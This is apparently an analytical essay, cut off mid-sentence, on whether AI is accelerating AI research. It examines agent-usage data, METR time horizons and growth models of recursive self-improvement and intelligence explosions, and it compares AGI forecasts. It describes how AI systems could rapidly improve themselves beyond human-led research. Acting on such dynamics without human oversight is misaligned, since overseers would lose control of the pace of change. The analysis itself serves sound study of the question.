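In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. When a survey asked the researchers what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that they found the agents useful.

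### Why METR's horizons are so much longer

METR's curve can be fitted to OpenAI's figures, taking three hours (more exactly 2.8, the geometric midpoint) for the shorter group of tasks and twice that for the longer one:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
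| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon in October was about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. It doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests. But the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. The curve became flatter, which means agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones.

Two points are too few to fit a curve confidently, and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the range of the data. However, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses more of OpenAI's data and reaches a similar conclusion. Naam puts OpenAI's 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes, after a generous adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Google DeepMind published a comparable chart for its model Gemini 4 Argon, covering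 a single period, from which Naam reads an 80 percent horizon of about nine minutes. By his calculation, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

Part of the gap comes from comparing the AI with METR's testers, who have never seen the code before and so take about as long as a new employee or contractor would. An engineer who knows the project might finish the same task up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's testers 27 hours could then take somebody at OpenAI three, which would explain most of the twelvefold gap at 50 percent but not the 33-fold gap at 80 percent.

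The rest probably comes from the messiness of real requests. METR writes its tasks so that a stranger can understand them and a program can grade the results. A researcher who asks an agent to find out why last night's run was slow may leave out much of what the agent needs to know, and may reject code that passes every test if it is hard to maintain. Such requests can go wrong however short they are, which fits the flat curve.

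OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in this choice, not only from better models. For example, people may have learned to avoid requests that always fail. But if researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than ability does. OpenAI's published figures do not show which effect is larger.

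METR's horizons may still be a good guide to the trend, even though Naam is right that they are a poor guide to how much research a company can leave to agents today. If the in-house 50 percent horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 27 hours in about 18 months. The in-house 80 percent horizon is a better reason for scepticism. If it is still under an hour by late 2027, while METR's figures have grown another tenfold, progress on clean tasks will have transferred poorly to the work that matters for self-improvement.

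### From tasks to researchers

Even an accurate success rate does not give the speed-up of a researcher. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl devised for machines with several processors, shows why. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose AI took over 46 percent of a researcher's work and did it instantly. The other 54 percent would take as long as before, so the researcher would finish at most 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. If explaining each automated task and checking the result took a fifth of the time the task used to take, the speed-up would fall to about 1.58 times. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work, so the tasks that are hardest to automate come to limit the speed-up most.

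OpenAI's 46 percent is the success rate for tasks of one length that researchers chose to delegate, not a share of all the work. In August, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote. According to the Russian report, staff in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

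Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more coding when it takes less time. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this implies for a researcher's total output. If coding once took half the time, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, cutting coding time to zero could at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that the proportions changed. Researchers may now write code to test ideas that they would once have rejected after thinking about them.

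Thomas Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model he tried. But he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. The assumption is doubtful because agents can write wordy code, and people produce throwaway code when it takes no effort. A commenter on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

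Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are also inconclusive. A May review by METR (2026) concluded that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's own earlier trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### From researchers to progress

AI can speed up researchers' work more than it speeds up overall progress, because experiments also need computing power and time. Suppose a project takes four weeks of human work followed by a four-week training run. If AI doubles the speed of the human work, the project takes six weeks instead of eight, which is only a third faster. OpenAI lists computing power among the limits that may become more important as others disappear, and expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

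The most direct way to measure progress is to check whether each company's models are improving faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusual access to the company's internal data. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result, which is that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

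METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but said other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that the benefit came mainly from AI helping people and only a little from AI working alone. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

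Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The measured acceleration also depends on where one splits the data. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates that Anthropic made when Mythos Preview came out. Splitting the data at Claude Opus 4.5 gave an increase from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Splitting it at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, gave a factor of 4.28, because one unusually good model then determined almost the whole slope. METR's later figure is based on more models, but a year is still a short time to measure a change in speed.

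Not everyone accepts that AI was the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than moving ahead of them. METR's finding about training computation is only a partial answer to the argument about inputs, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

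OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. On its internal version of the same index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17 percent faster, although the two figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods. OpenAI's rate is also an average over more than a year. Its median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and before June the agents still ran for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. Any large effect on finished models would therefore have had only a few months to appear.

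## Whether a human-level system would improve itself rapidly

In 2026, AI speeds up AI research mainly by helping human researchers. The argument for an intelligence explosion concerns a later stage, when AI does nearly all the research, so each improvement enlarges the workforce that makes the next one. Progress might then accelerate without more people or chips, or it might slow because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

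### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He welcomed the prospect, and opened the article by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early.

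Six years earlier, Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) had set a lower requirement. In it, the explosion starts as soon as people have a machine "good enough" to design a better one, whatever its other abilities.

The philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument into three steps in *The Singularity* (2010): AI will reach the human level, then pass it, and then go far beyond it. The second step depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that produces more intelligent ones when people improve the method. Programming is probably extendible, since people can usually improve software. Having children isn't extendible, and neither is copying a human brain into a computer, because a better copying technique only gives a more exact copy. The New Atlantis, reporting on a talk by Chalmers, adds that the first system need not be very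 intelligent, as long as it can create one more intelligent than itself.

In terms of today's AI companies, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers build a system that can do the work of AI researchers.
2. They can run many copies of it, and each copy works faster than a person.
3. The copies build a better system.
4. The better system makes the next improvement sooner, and this continues for many rounds.

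The second premise is the easiest to support. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many automated researchers one company could run. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day, so the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that an expert AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. The company would also have to stop using those chips to serve its customers.

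Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Chalmers calls a similar assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought denying it might be the most promising way to resist the argument. A journal published replies from 27 authors, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis, though economists have since done so.

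### Why self-improvement may not need AGI

None of the four premises requires AGI. The first requires a system that can do AI research, and the others concern what follows if such a system exists. Good's 1965 definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one, the design of machines. A system could be excellent at designing machines and still be unable to run a hospital ward or comfort a child.

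The argument involves AGI only if it is meant to reach Good's conclusion that machines would surpass human intelligence in general. That conclusion requires a fifth premise, that gains at AI research carry over to other kinds of work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value elsewhere. In their model, better algorithms raise the narrow capabilities, which produce better algorithms, and whether this loop accelerates does not depend on the broad capabilities. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields.

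AI research may itself need most of what people mean by general intelligence. A researcher has to choose questions, remember what has failed before and notice when a promising result is a fluke. Models were still weak at this sort of judgment in METR's November tests. If the last tenth of AI research is as hard to automate as all other work, a system that can do all AI research will not arrive long before AGI. Chan and colleagues, however, expect AI research to be automated before most other work, because it takes place on computers, has many clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best.

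The claim that AGI is not imminent therefore does not rule out rapid self-improvement. Suppose a sceptic forecasts no AGI for ten years because current models can't learn on the job. To defend the forecast, the sceptic also has to argue that no system good enough at AI research will appear in that time, or that such a system wouldn't remove the weakness. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example, in which a narrow system pursuing higher benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn efficiently and update their parameters while people use them. But the system might also become very good at whatever it can test inside a data centre and learn little about hospitals, because the information it needs isn't in the data centre.

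### The growth model

Economists usually analyse the fourth premise with a model that Charles Jones devised in 1995 to explain technological progress. *A* is the quality of AI software, which one can think of as the amount of useful work it gets out of a given number of chips. *L* is research effort. The model is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes the effect of adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, the same researchers improve the software half as fast once it is four times as good.

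There is plenty of evidence that β is above zero. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen in a wide range of industries while research effort rose. In AI, companies have already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate if people get more work done in a given time and can build on what others have preserved, as they did after the invention of printing.

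If the number of human researchers stays the same, growth slows. But when AI does the research, *L* grows with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting *L* = *kA* into the formula gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

Everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β, or equivalently whether the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, that is 2^0.1, or 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. With λ at 0.35, each doubling takes about 11 percent longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the two cases develop like this:

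| | λ = 0.6, *r* = 1.2 | λ = 0.35, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
| Time for ten doublings | 45 months | 100 months |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 2 times the initial rate | 0.35 times the initial rate |

At *r* = 1, ten doublings would take 60 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, so even the case that fizzles out brings enormous progress within nine years. In the case that "explodes", the pace of progress takes almost four years to double. *Against the singularity hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate from the claim that this will cause a break in human history. An *r* slightly above 1 supports only the first claim.

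Even in the accelerating case, the returns must fall at some point, because chips can do only so much, however good the software. Otherwise the doubling times would keep shrinking by a constant percentage, and infinitely many of them would fit into about seven and a half years. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. If that is roughly right, the limits are too distant to prevent a large acceleration, but the wide range shows that they are very uncertain.

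### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from past growth. If software improves at a steady rate, the growth of *L* must offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. This makes *r* equal to the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *L*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes the efficiency of AI to have grown by about 2.5 times a year and research staff by about 2.4 times. The ratio of the logarithms of these figures gives an *r* of 1.07.

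Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from estimates of this kind that software progress could overcome diminishing returns with no additional chips. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article for Epoch AI, added estimates for several fields. Tadepalli lists these alongside a study of computer chess by Erdil and colleagues:

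| Estimate | Based on | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times against growth in research input | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

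Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The evidence therefore slightly favours acceleration but is far from establishing it.

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean. The figures average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 over three fields, so each doubling takes 24 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. However, a λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate each other's work. Other versions of the model don't allow λ to exceed 1. With λ set to 1 and *r* unchanged, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17.

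The estimates may also be wrong in ways that their ranges don't show. Companies' computing power grew very fast during the period they cover, and some apparent software improvements help much only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computation but fairly small ones with a little. If companies stopped adding chips, *r* could turn out lower than estimated. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and including them would raise *r*. The measure of research effort is also crude, since Ho and Whitfill count people who have published papers in a field. They warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and want companies to run experiments instead.

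### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model, better software means more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that this is an explosion of efficiency, not of intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also distinguishes an explosion of speed from one of intelligence. The difference matters because a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one very good researcher has. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

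Tadepalli therefore tracks two quantities, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which eventually limit the pace of research. A fixed number of chips also has to spread the same amount of work over more tasks if AI learns new ones without becoming more efficient. With Tadepalli's central figures, efficiency barely clears its threshold at 1.07, and the spread to new tasks clears its threshold easily at 3.45. When he varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

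He bases his confidence about the spread to new tasks on METR's time horizons. He assumes that research tasks follow a distribution in which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. By his formula, the horizon must double at least every 15 months, and METR's figures have doubled much faster than that. But the 80 percent horizon implied by OpenAI's records rose too slowly between March and October 2026 to double in 15 months. If reliable work inside companies is the right measure, his condition may not be met. That horizon is only a rough extrapolation, so it doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to collect better data.

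### The compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. The objection is that AI can multiply the researchers but not the computing power for their experiments, so chips will limit progress.

Economists describe such limits with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers *L* and computing power *K* have equal shares, research output *R* is

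*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *R* = 2/(1/*L* + 1/*K*). If *L* and *K* both equal 1, *R* is also 1. Ten times as many researchers raise output to 1.82, but even an unlimited number could not raise it above 2, because 1/*K* stays at 1. At this elasticity, no improvement in AI researchers could produce an explosion while the number of chips is fixed.

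The ceiling is extremely sensitive to the elasticity, though. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83. Unlimited researchers would then make progress about 30 times faster. Growth would still stall at that ceiling, but a year of progress would take only 12 days. With an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Ruling out a dramatic acceleration therefore requires showing that the elasticity is well below 1, not just that researchers and chips complement each other.

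Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily make this substitution will respond by buying much more computing power per employee, so the size of the response reveals the elasticity of substitution. They estimated it at 2.58, which means that the two are good substitutes and that limited computing power need not stop an intelligence explosion.

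They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's best model, rather than computing power as such. Chips got cheaper, but the best models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. Under this assumption, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. An explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as the software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

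The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures on how companies divided their computing power, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, in every year. They admit that this could make the estimate for large experiments badly wrong. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. The optimistic estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

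One reply to the objection is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by several orders of magnitude, so if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Davidson accepted this argument in a discussion of his post, but thought it was weaker against the version of the objection based on large experiments.

The other main reply is that small experiments may be enough. Researchers already use scaling laws to predict from small models how large ones will perform. If a test at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind only raises the starting level. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.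 Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports discouraging evidence that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have reduced the compute that training runs and experiments need, and could continue to do so. This is true of experiments that aim at a fixed level of ability, but an experiment as large as the company's biggest training run by definition uses the same share of the chips however efficient the software becomes. The disagreement is about which of these two kinds of experiment produces the important ideas.

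### How long each round takes

Even with enough chips, a new model takes time to train. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. Ord calls the time from one improved system to the next the "generation time", and shows that the standard growth model gives misleading results because it ignores it.

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems whose research doubles the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. After four years their speed is infinite. Ord proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes falls towards zero fast enough. If each round takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds only a finite amount.

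This rules out infinite ability, but growth could still be rapid. If each generation took three months and added the square of the current level of ability, ability would go from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. That rule is deliberately extreme, and there is no evidence that AI follows anything like it, but it shows that slow training runs alone don't make an explosion impossible. Slow runs matter more if each generation brings only a modest gain.

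Companies can also shorten the loop by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. But on a fixed number of chips, a training run a third as long provides only a third of the computation, so efficiency gains used to save time can't also be used to make the next model better.

Physical experiments are harder to speed up, since a new drug needs trials in patients and a new chip design needs a factory. Software might therefore improve itself rapidly in a data centre while medicine and robotics advance much more slowly.

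Factories are also part of a slower version of the loop, in which capable AI earns money and companies spend it on chips, which they use to build more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening inside AI companies. This slower loop could speed up progress over several years even if software can't do so alone, but it depends on construction, electricity and investors' patience.

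### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation of whether AI progress is already accelerating itself. By their estimate, self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15 percent would have required a more than ninefold increase.

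The fourfold figure is very probably too high, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. If the return were as high as Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would be about 8 percent and the loop might already be strong enough. The calculation makes it more likely than not that the loop was too weak in mid-2026, but we can't tell from it by how much. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and note that the share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

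An acceleration could also be real but brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is much better at improving some parts of the process than others. Amdahl's law applies to computing costs too, so making half of a company's programs infinitely efficient would only halve its computing bill. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

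*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names François Chollet among the critics who believe that diminishing returns or more fundamental constraints will prevent runaway self-improvement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, expects models to become reliable at many things that now rarely work, but not to become intelligent enough in any one field to transform it. His prediction matches AI's record on ordinary office tasks better than its record in mathematics since the autumn.

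### After the Riemann proof

A few days after Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it marked the arrival of superintelligence. According to Hindustan Times, he argued that the hypothesis was harder than the problems in nearly every other field, so a lack of raw intelligence can no longer be holding AI back elsewhere, and the remaining limits are knowledge of each field and its practical constraints. He concluded that models will be able to automate all of AI research and be "clearly superhuman at improving themselves".

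Wang treats difficulty as a single scale, so that a system that can do the hardest tasks can also do all the easier ones. The evidence on AI research doesn't fit that. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Those problems are surely easier than the Riemann hypothesis by any human standard. Wang may be right that the system only lacks knowledge and context, but these have been the hard part of automating most jobs.

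Eliezer Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that the methods behind the proof will extend to anything one can definitely test, is harder to dismiss. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him comparing the proof to a private company's announcement that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Nobody can make a bomb from that uranium yet, but the same process may enrich it to weapons grade. Yudkowsky adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say it was merely a famous problem that happened to suit AI.

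How widely his claim applies depends on how much of AI research one can test conclusively. A company may have to commit most of its chips for three months to learn whether a new training method beats the old one at full size, so it can't test ten thousand ideas this way to find the one that works.

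## Surveys, forecasts and their track record

None of the tests or models so far yields a date for AGI, so forecasts have to rely on judgment. Some take the median answer from hundreds of experts, and others come from a few people who follow the field closely. The surveys mostly point to the middle of this century or later, while the best-known individuals expect AGI in the next few years, though the two groups are often predicting different things.

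### What the surveys asked

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Another question was when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

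The two dates should be close together, not 69 years apart, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do each of a surgeon's tasks better than the surgeon, they can do surgery. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions were about what would be feasible. Grace and colleagues did not know what caused it, but the wording is the most likely reason. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something small and "occupation" of a whole person at work. The answers were also unstable, since the same survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164. A writer who quotes only one of these figures can make researchers seem to expect AGI within their own careers or long after their deaths.

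For a panel report in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, asked about methods rather than dates. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This doesn't imply a date, since a respondent might have expected a new approach the following year. It is also unclear which approaches counted as current. OpenAI's o1 had come out only six months before the report, and respondents who doubted that larger text predictors would be enough might have answered differently about models like o1, which add reinforcement learning.

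The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more exactly. To qualify, a system must be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute questioned a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

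The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year, on the same assumption, was 2047. With the 20 percent chance that the panel doesn't agree this century included, the experts' answers imply a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and an even chance only by about 2057.

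No human meets this standard, since nobody outperforms nine in ten professionals in every office job. A footnote in the same survey report describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, which sounds even harder. Respondents also had to predict what a panel would agree on, and panels can be slow to agree. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented earlier results, found an error in its treatment of another question framed this way, and the institute revised the report. The respondents answered before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results, so some may now give earlier dates.

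### People who name a date

Shane Legg has hardly changed his forecast in 15 years. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028. In November 2026, Digg reported that he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, a figure he called provisional. Legg defines Minimal AGI as AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. That is much easier than beating nine in ten professionals, which is the survey's standard for AGI. Legg and the median expert could in principle both be right, with Minimal AGI arriving in 2027 and the survey's AGI in 2050, but progress would have to slow a great deal in between.

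Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In early 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, according to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026). In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". Both forecasts put AGI at about 2029. At times in 2025 he also said five to ten years, so his forecast seems to have moved later and then earlier again.

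Anthropic's forecast is earlier and more ambitious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre was quite likely within two to three years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the company's description of such a system, which would outperform the most capable humans, work by itself for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and no public model fits that description.

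Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade off. He thought agents lacked too many abilities, including the ability to keep learning, for all the gaps to be fixed in a year or two. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #169* that Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement. The move suggests that he considers self-improvement worth working on now, though it doesn't show that he has changed his forecast.

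François Chollet said in 2025 that his estimate of the time left until AGI had fallen from about ten years to five, or around 2030, mainly because models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them. Astra's success at his foundation's games does not seem to have convinced him that AGI is here, since the foundation plans a harder test.

### Kokotajlo's changing forecast

Few people have published as many dates for AGI as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. He is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he and his colleague Eli Lifland collect their past median forecasts for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts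 at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the early figures are reconstructed from answers to other questions.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
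| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 to late 2030. Several newspapers reported in the winter of 2025–26 that he had abandoned a confident prediction of 2027, but he had never been confident of that year. The scenario used the single year he thought most likely, which can come well before the median. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, and still put most of the probability after 2028.

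The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, so it should come well before AGI.

In the summer the project added a simple way to estimate that date. If AI currently makes coding *u* times as fast, *u* − 1 measures the gain. The method assumes that the gain doubles every *d* months until the speed-up reaches *U*, the level of an Automated Coder:

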